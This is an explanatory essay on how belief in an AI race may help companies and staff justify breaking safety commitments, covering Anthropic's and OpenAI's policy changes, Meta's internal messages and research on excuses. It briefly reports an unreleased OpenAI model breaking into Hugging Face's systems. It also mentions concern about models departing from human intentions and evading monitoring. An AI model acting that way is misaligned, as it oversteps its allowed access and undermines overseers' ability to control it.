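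It is much less clear that China's government is racing toward AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that it was not. They saw no sign of a major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project, and thought the government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI to grow the economy. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification." According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

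In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear to be racing to build superintelligence. They also doubted the United States was consistently doing so, because it had repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to China.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Public plans and speeches would not reveal a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues say they are describing only China's public behavior. The critics are also less independent of each other than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the essay in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him to support their view.

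Some of the disagreement comes from treating several contests as one. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes an American action plan that treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor." RAND, an American research organization, instead describes five related races, in which countries compete to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, adopt it across their economies, dominate the global market and manage its risks. China could be competing hard to put AI into its factories without secretly training enormous models.

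Even a real race to AGI would not show that a rival was breaking an agreement. A country that badly wants to win may still keep its promise because it fears losing or fears an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its opponent does. An engineer who has heard for years that China will never stop may overlook this and assume that China is cheating.

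### A training run 4 percent over the threshold

Suppose several countries agree that developers must declare every training run that uses more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer may go ahead with a declared run, but it must give inspectors access to the model and wait 30 days before releasing it. One company plans a run just below the threshold. A hardware fault forces the team to repeat part of the work, and the final count is 1.04 × 10^26, 4 percent over the threshold, though nobody outside the company knows this.

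| What someone might say | Kind of justification | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| "We have no choice. If we lose a month, we lose everything." | Denial of responsibility | The delay would cost the company its lead, and the lead decides the contest |
| "It's 4 percent, and we were only redoing lost work." | Denial of injury | The excess adds no danger, and nobody relies on the declaration |
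| "Do you think the Chinese are declaring theirs?" | Social weighting | Chinese developers are hiding runs above the threshold |
| "The inspectors will hand our methods to our rivals." | Condemnation of the condemners | The inspectors leak, or favor other companies |
| "The country needs this model." | Appeal to higher loyalties | The model matters to national security, and declaring the run would endanger that |
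| "Every lab rounds down." | Social weighting | Other developers also leave small excesses undeclared |
| "We test more than anyone. The rule is meant for the others." | Ledger justification | The company really is more careful, and inspectors would find nothing it had missed |

The excuses about harm and rounding down would work in any industry. The race narrative makes the other five more believable, though some of those are better than others.

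"We have no choice" is the excuse closest to the race narrative, and it is easy to check. If the company is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, it will still be 60 days ahead after the 30-day wait. If the rival declares its own runs, it will lose 30 days too, and the lead will return to 90. The excuse therefore holds only if the lead is less than a month and the rival doesn't lose the same 30 days, so it usually depends on the separate claim that the rival cheats.

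Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap could weaken this excuse, because a company gains little of lasting value by saving 30 days if rivals catch up within months. But an executive could also read the figures as proof that a rival is right behind. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation instead of slowing it. However, much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules, and the 30-day wait in this example is a delay however well designed it is.

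The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives a much starker version of having no choice. In its account, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each launches an unfinished system because it is more afraid that the other will get there first. But Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma rather than an inevitable race. Both sides would be better off holding back, and they can do so if each trusts the other. On this view states have a choice, though it's a hard one for a government that can't see what its rival is doing.

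The claim that 4 percent does no harm may be correct about the model itself, because a run slightly above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below. But the declarations are useful only if other countries can believe them. If those countries later discover an undeclared run, they can't easily tell whether it exceeded the threshold by 4 percent or 400 percent, or how many other runs the company hid.

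"The Chinese aren't declaring theirs" and "every lab rounds down" are both social weighting, but they justify a violation in different ways. If a foreign rival is cheating, the agreement may seem to have failed already, leaving the company with no obligation to follow it. Alibek heard a claim of this kind. If other laboratories round down, the violation merely looks small, even if the agreement is working well. This second excuse doesn't require an enemy, and an employee might believe it after a single conversation with a friend at another company.

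A company could reasonably worry that inspectors would leak its trade secrets, since a leak would do real damage. If the worry were sincere, the company could ask for different inspectors or stricter secrecy before the problem arose. The company that calls itself the careful one should have the least to fear from an inspection. Whether its carefulness could justify breaking an agreement is a separate question that depends heavily on what rivals would do.

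The replacement excuse fits this case badly, because the company would break the agreement by not declaring its own run, and no rival can do that in its place. Someone on the team might say that if they don't build the model, another company will, but the agreement lets them build it. The excuse would fit much better if the agreement banned large runs altogether.

Belief in the race can also lead someone to break an agreement without giving them an excuse. In the earlier decision model, a manager complies because her gain of 100 is less than her expected penalty of 50 plus her moral cost of 80. If she believes that saving a month could decide the race, her gain might rise to 140, and she would hide the run while feeling as guilty as before. If she thinks the government would never punish a company it needs, her expected penalty falls instead. Neither change is neutralization, which would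 lower her moral cost.

### The engineer, the executive and the official

The engineer who counts the operations knows exactly how far the run went over the limit. She knows almost nothing about what foreign laboratories declare, so she has to take other people's word that they cheat. She may gain little by hiding the run, but she would have to sign a false record, so she probably needs an excuse the most. Her most likely excuses are that her managers decided and that she owes it to her team. The employees in Campbell's interviews who thought of themselves as soldiers could use both. Or she may sign only because she fears losing her job, as many of WorldCom's accountants did.

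An executive has more to gain and knows more about competitors. If he has spent years telling legislators that such rules would let China win, he may never have accepted the agreement, in which case he has no sense of obligation to neutralize. He might also avoid giving an order by asking the team to "take another look" at whether the repeated work counts toward the total, the sort of hint Bandura described.

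A government's approval changes how the other two see the breach. If a ministry tells the company not to file, the engineer may not think she is breaking a rule. But the ministry is breaking its own promise to other countries. It will probably say that national security comes first, and it may believe this. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Such an official probably would not worry much about an undeclared 4 percent.

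The engineer can blame the executive, the executive can blame the government, and the government can blame a foreign rival whom neither the engineer nor the executive can question. Of the three, only the government has intelligence services that might find out whether the rival is cheating. If officials repeat the claim that it is cheating without checking, everyone below them can act on it in good faith. The Soviet scientists were in roughly this position after 1969.

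### Two companies in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up strangers online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company in a "technological race", but the instructions did not mention AI.

Each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But winners who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of their choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

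From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely at 90 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither.

The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one version, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their opponent had just done so. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent. In the statistical model the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

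The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 without it). In a simpler analysis that did not treat this situation separately, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

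Participants also had good reasons to choose Unsafe even without an excuse. Two players who stay Safe for nine rounds share the prize and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, that player's chance of a setback is less than 7 percent, and their expected earnings are about 103 units.

Nobody in the experiment had promised to play Safe, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so participants had little to feel guilty about. The experiment therefore measures how people react to competition rather than how they justify their choices. Because every participant had a rival, it also can't show how much the competition itself mattered. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results do not isolate the effect of one player's choice on the other's next move. They asked participants afterwards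 to explain their choices but did not use the answers in their published results.

The finding about opponents could still matter for an agreement. If people match a rival's risky choices simply to avoid losing, one visible breach could lead to others, even among developers who need no excuse.

### Surveys and role-playing games

No published study appears to have tested directly whether believing in an AI race makes people more willing to break an agreement on AI. Recent surveys cover only related topics. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on which kinds of regulation people prefer, such as whether they would put safety before innovation and whether they want international or national rules. The experiment didn't test whether people would obey the rules if a rival might not.

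*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI was beneficial were more likely to support these uses, but so were people who saw greater risks in it, which the researchers had not expected. Some of the people who saw greater risks may have wanted their own country to have a dangerous technology before its enemies did, which would fit the race narrative. But supporting military AI is very different from being willing to breach an agreement, and the respondents were members of the public, not the people who would count the computing operations.

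Role-playing games come closer to the decision itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the organizers of Intelligence Rising observed while running the game, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government. Strong safety efforts frequently failed near the end because a country that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in power. These are the organizers' own observations, and players may have acted out the story they expected from a game built around a race, so the results are better evidence of what people think a race is like than of how they would act in one.

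The case that belief in an AI race could supply excuses for breaking an agreement therefore rests on research about other violations, such as the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues and by Danzer and Holzmann, in which participants had little to lose. An engineer deciding whether to sign a false record could lose her career, but she has also heard about the race for years from people she trusts. These experiments don't show which would matter more to her.

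## What have AI companies said when competition conflicted with their commitments?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model may be, but AI companies have made weaker commitments, and some have said how competition affects those commitments. A company that openly rewrites its own policy breaks no rule, even if people had relied on the old version. If it falls short of a pledge it signed with governments, it breaks its word to others, and if it breaks a law, it can also face penalties.

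| Date | What happened | Kind of act | Did the company or its staff mention rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta staff discussed training AI on pirated books | Possible breach of copyright law | Yes, in private |
| October 2024 | Anthropic reported four lapses under its safety policy | Lapse under its own policy | No |
| March 2025 | Google released a model before publishing its safety report | Alleged breach of a signed pledge | No |
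| April 2025 | OpenAI said it might adjust safeguards if a rival released a risky system | Open revision of its own policy | Yes |
| February 2026 | A watchdog said OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard | Alleged breach of law | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Open revision of its own policy | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI suspended some training | Slowdown | No |

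In public, these companies mentioned rivals when they changed a rule, but not when they responded to accusations of breaking one. Seven well-documented cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern would be plausible, because a company that answers an accusation with "our rivals do the same" admits the act. Kaptein and van Helvoort would expect it to dispute the facts or the rule before mentioning rivals.

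### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer quotes an early statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

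The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post the same day. The first was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The second reason was a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth over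 regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. RAND, for example, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing that the rule was gone, unlike WorldCom's accountants, who appeared to follow a rule while defeating its purpose.

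The policy itself contains the argument that rivals would overtake Anthropic, which is not quite any of the three reasons. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the case for the careful developer, with Anthropic as the careful one. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

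Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to the press. Semafor reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the press coverage could easily miss that Anthropic was preparing for a situation it did not think had arrived.

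Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people usually explain Anthropic's decision to change the policy by competitive pressure, and that this explanation is oversimplified but doesn't seem wrong. He also reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the rules before reaching the higher levels. The critics still have a point, because a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and it commits the company to very little if the company can withdraw it then.

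On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that its newest model had not. The timing supports both sides, because a company would drop a rule around then if it wanted to escape it, or if it had found it couldn't tell whether the rule applied.

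The policy replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed those measures, delaying development if necessary.

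These commitments pass one test of a sincere argument about rivals, because they state what rivals would have to do for Anthropic to hold back. But the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose there are four such competitors, and each has an 80 percent chance of having strong safety measures, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is 41 percent (0.8^4), and Anthropic would need strong evidence about each one. If Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful, which is probably the usual situation, these commitments don't require it to delay anything.

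In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not require it to pause. It is more constrained by the rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve a risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway.

Anthropic was entitled to change the rule and gave an arguable reason for the change, so it had no violation to justify. The documents can't show how much that reason influenced the decision, because a company that only wanted to sell more powerful models would also have gained from the change.

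### OpenAI's provision on rivals

OpenAI had put a similar argument into its safety policy ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards for models that reach "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, meaning that they could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. It requires safeguards even during development for "Critical" models, which could create new ways of causing severe harm.

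The framework's "Marginal risk" section allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the provision in much the same terms. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

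The provision is stricter than the ordinary excuse that someone else will do it anyway. That excuse relies on a prediction, while OpenAI would have to show that the rival had already acted. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased, and the answer depends on the kind of danger.

A terrorist who wants help making a weapon needs only one badly guarded model, so a second may add little danger. But each model that could cause harm by itself adds to the risk. If two such models each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total chance from 2 percent to almost 4 percent. The framework covers both dangers, but a rival's release is a much weaker argument when the danger is a model causing harm by itself.

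The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 60. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it could drop to 61. If the rival then dropped to 40, OpenAI could drop to 41.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account less conspicuously, when its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The special conditions on adjusting safeguards don't apply to this step, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

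The provision justifies in advance a change to a rule that OpenAI controls. Because OpenAI published the conditions, outsiders can check whether it has met them. This makes the provision less convenient as an excuse than a vague appeal to competition, and is some evidence that the people who drafted it meant it seriously.

OpenAI did not invoke the provision in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its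 research.

So a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI paused for only two weeks, and it did so after an embarrassing break-in, when it also had legal and commercial reasons to look careful. The case doesn't show that it would have slowed down without the break-in.

OpenAI also missed a target of its own. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and on August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, and it had not determined that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level. It didn't use competitors as an excuse, and its announcement doesn't mention the earlier expectation.

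The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), in which case it had nothing to justify.

### Accusations of broken pledges and laws

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to be open about how they carried them out, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set. The pledge isn't legally binding, but the companies made it to governments and can't change it on their own.

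Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. It had earlier said that the first release was experimental.

In its answer, Google disputes what the pledge required and doesn't mention competitors. There is some support for Google's reading, since the pledge includes a promise of openness but no deadline for each release. The parliamentarians' reading fits the pledge's purpose better, since a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the model. The timing may well reflect pressure to release quickly, but Google's public statements don't show what its managers told themselves.

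Now that Anthropic has changed its policy and no longer promises to pause on its own, it might one day develop a model that it agreed not to develop under the Seoul commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could also redefine which risks it finds intolerable. A company could therefore weaken its signed pledge by openly revising its policy, without clearly breaking the pledge.

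Part of this is now law in California. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification if they materially change it. They may still revise their rules, but they can be fined for ignoring a published one.

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The group said the framework required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also carry out long tasks autonomously.

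The disputed sentence requires such safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Cybersecurity is a tracked category, and the sentence doesn't mention autonomy, which supports the watchdog's reading. But the sentence appears in a table as the response to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI's. The company may have always understood the rule this way, or it may have adopted this reading when it needed it. We can't tell which from its public reply, but messages from before the release could settle the question.

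OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their legal duties in documents separate from their own safety frameworks. When OpenAI published its document in May 2026, it wrote that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Separating the two makes it clearer what the law covers, but it may also let a company relax its voluntary practices without having to answer to a regulator.

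In October 2024, Anthropic reported some smaller lapses that nobody had accused it of. It said it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It had also replaced some specified test tasks, left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish a required safety margin. It said that the extra three days had produced better tests and that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk.

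This last claim is a denial of injury, though it may also be true, since three days is a small delay. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months. It said the old one had led to rushed work, and it did not mention any competitor. The explanation is plausible, but a company can use the same reasoning to loosen any rule it finds inconvenient.

### What Meta's staff wrote about pirated books

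The best evidence of what employees say among themselves comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which authors accused Meta of copying their books to train its Llama models. Early in 2025 the court released internal Meta messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated books and papers.

Some employees were uneasy. One wrote that torrenting, a way of sharing large files, "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Another thought that pirated material should be beyond the company's ethical threshold. So at least some staff seem to have accepted a rule against piracy, and not only because they feared a lawsuit.

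In February 2023 a research engineer at Meta suggested getting the books and letting executives decide, asking for forgiveness rather than permission. When a colleague raised the legal risk, he answered that in the worst case Meta would find out that the practice was allowed, while "a gazillion" startups had simply pirated the books. In a later email, a product director called LibGen essential for matching the best models' scores and wrote that OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, were known by word of mouth to be using it. The director also wrote that executives had approved its use after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta would not disclose it.

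The engineer's message is an example of social weighting. He wrote it while the staff were still discussing what to do, so it is closer to a neutralization than anything in the companies' public statements. His claim about rivals was hearsay, like the reports Soviet recruits received about American weapons, and it's unclear whether anyone at Meta checked it.

The messages don't show that this claim changed the decision. The email also describes a large gain, and a manager who wanted better scores might have approved the library even if no rival used it. The mention of OpenAI and Mistral could also have been ordinary business information, meant to show that Meta would fall behind without the books. The messages also don't show whether the argument about startups persuaded the uneasy employees.

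The legal position is less clear than the word "pirated" suggests. In June 2025 the judge ruled, on the evidence the authors had presented, that training on their books was fair use, but he stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He left open a separate claim that Meta had illegally shared books while downloading them. Some staff may therefore have sincerely believed that the training was legal. The authors' lawyers chose which messages to highlight, so the collection probably makes the staff look more cavalier than a random sample would.

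### Critics and people who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. Most people who minimize harm don't give such figures, so if people at Anthropic are excusing their work, they can't all be doing it by denying the danger.

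By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. Its August pause is one example that supports the second claim. Robinson was well placed to see how the company treated safety work, but neither account shows how executives justified particular decisions to themselves.

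On October 8, Yoshua Bengio asked employees of frontier AI companies who prioritize safety to leave. His appeal directly challenges those who stay because they think a less careful person would take their job. Leaving would be more effective if many did it together, since a company may simply replace one person who resigns.

In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited Anthropic's February decision on pausing. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Anthropic had already given its reasons for that decision, so the disagreement is partly about whether pausing alone would do any good. The accusation of racing to be first goes beyond that disagreement, because the argument about reckless rivals hardly justifies pulling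 ahead of them.

Some leaders have used the replacement excuse when they had no commitment to explain away. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Elon Musk saying in June 2025 that he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI out of fear. He said he then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His claim that AI is happening anyway is an argument about replacement, but his wish to participate is a preference that would lead him to take part even if his own company made things worse.

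The same supplement says AI researchers now often argue that China will build the technology if they don't, but that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. If so, it can't be the reason they started, although it could be a sincere reason for continuing. Its writers, who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, admit that they are guessing about motives. They think incentives explain only part of what developers do, and put more weight on optimism and on people getting used to extreme risks.

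### Research on developers' own accounts

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in *AI and Society*, discusses justifications that don't depend on having a competitor. It draws on earlier studies that asked AI developers about their moral responsibility, and relates their answers to the "problem of many hands", in which each contributor can say the others are responsible. This is similar to Bandura's diffusion of responsibility.

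According to the article, developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a strong professional community that could scrutinize their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their convictions. This fits the idea that some developers accept a standard and need a reason to set it aside. The article is mainly a moral argument built on other people's studies, so it can't show how common the excuses are or whether they come before the decisions.

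*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for what Frimpong calls ethics suppression, in which a company keeps its ethical oversight but the oversight has little influence on decisions. Frimpong coded company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work for signs of competitive pressure and for whether reviewers could delay or change a product.

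Frimpong found the same gap at all four companies. Each had visible principles and review bodies, and none openly rejected ethics, but the reviewers often had only an advisory role and less time as competition increased. If he is right, many employees may never face a clear choice between a rule and a deadline, and so have little to justify, because the review ends before anyone has to break a rule.

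His method makes the role of competition hard to judge. He chose companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies, so he could not compare them with companies that faced less competition or had no such controversies. Competition also explains some of the events poorly. Google's break with its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the rush to release chatbots. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk.

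Frimpong acknowledges that he coded the material alone, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records. His study helps describe how oversight can lose influence, but it provides little evidence of how anyone justified their decisions to themselves. We would learn more from a few hundred messages like Meta's, written at several companies before the decisions.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's answer

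In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that races only because others do should welcome such limits. Altman and Brockman also praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they don't present the race simply as something forced on them.

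Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress toward such limits by pretraining loss, the error that remains after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which was a modest but real sacrifice because, as he admitted, they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his explanation that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

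Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to relying on loss alone because it misses what models learn in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where they practice tasks and receive rewards for success.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

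Kaplan also thought developers could alter their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. He thought a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He proposed also tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

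These objections are substantive, and Kaplan offered terms of his own, which is what a developer that sincerely wanted a workable limit would do. But a company that wanted to delay a limit could also raise good technical objections, and each company may prefer measures that make it look less dangerous. Better evidence of the companies' sincerity will come when a limit would stop one of them from training a model it wants to train.

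## What makes justifications harder to use?

When a limit stops a company from training a model, some of its employees will probably look for reasons the limit doesn't apply. The people who write the limit can make those reasons harder to find, which criminologists call "removing excuses."

The criminologist Ronald Clarke argued that it is often easier to prevent a crime by changing the situation than by changing the offender. His early methods, such as steering locks on cars, made crimes harder, riskier or less profitable. In 1997 he and Ross Homel added methods for removing excuses, because researchers had begun to apply the approach to tax evasion, drunk driving and theft from employers. Many otherwise law-abiding people commit these offenses, and they tend to want a justification for doing so.

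A justification usually depends on a claim about the facts or on some vagueness in the rule. It becomes much harder to believe when the person can see that the claim is false or that the rule plainly covers the case. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which collects crime-prevention methods for police, lists examples such as signs reading "Shoplifting is stealing", signatures for customs declarations and easy library checkout. A shoplifter who sees the sign will find it harder to tell himself that taking a lipstick isn't really theft. A traveler who has signed a form listing the duty-free limits can't easily claim later that he didn't know them. If checking out a book takes ten seconds, a reader can't tell herself that the queue forced her to walk out with it.

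Measures like these can also work without affecting anyone's conscience. When Australian stores began requiring receipts for refunds, refund fraud fell markedly, but the requirement also made fraud harder to commit. To find out whether removing an excuse matters by itself, researchers have to keep the opportunity to act dishonestly the same, as Bersoff did in his overpayment experiment.

### Telling employees why their excuses fail

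Companies usually take the simpler approach of arguing against the excuse. In *Don't Even Think About It!*, Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018) gave people workplace scenarios and asked whether they would comply with a computer security policy. Messages that rebutted excuses strongly reduced people's intention to break the policy. Purely informational messages reduced it weakly, and appeals to social norms had no effect. When the scenario suggested an excuse, only the rebuttals worked.

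Barlow also worked on a 2013 scenario experiment, in which messages rebutting excuses reduced intentions to break rules about as much as messages about punishment did. That is encouraging for an organization with few ways to punish people. But both experiments measured what people said they would do in hypothetical situations, which may not match what they would do at work.

*Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?* (Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance, 2020) describes an attempt to rebut employees' justifications at the regional branch of an energy company in the United Arab Emirates. The branch's software rejected weak passwords, so the IT staff thought passwords were not a problem. But the software couldn't detect reused passwords and missed names in other languages. Employees defended their password habits with remarks such as "no one knows my mother's maiden name".

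All participants learned about the password policy, discussed the weaknesses of their own passwords and saw a quick way to make a strong, memorable one. The trainer also went through eight common excuses with 66 employees and explained why each was bad. Another 21 employees didn't get this part of the training. Of the 66 who did, 62 answered the surveys before and after the session.

Afterwards, the employees who had heard the rebuttals had a firmer intention to use strong passwords than the others did. They were also less willing to accept five of the excuses, including lack of time and the claim that nobody gets hurt. The training had no statistically significant effect on the excuse that other people's passwords are even worse. This is a form of social weighting, which the race narrative makes especially easy to use. However, the training accounted for 3.6 percent of the variation in answers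 about this excuse, nearly as much as the 4.0 percent for denial of responsibility, where the effect was significant. Because the comparison group was so small, the study can't show that social weighting is harder to argue away.

The study has other weaknesses. Employees chose the session that suited their schedule, so they weren't randomly assigned to groups, and the researchers didn't check their actual passwords. The trained employees had also just heard a trainer explain why an excuse is bad, so they knew which answer the trainer hoped for. Three weeks later their answers were still better than before the session, but only 20 of them replied, and the researchers didn't survey the comparison group again.

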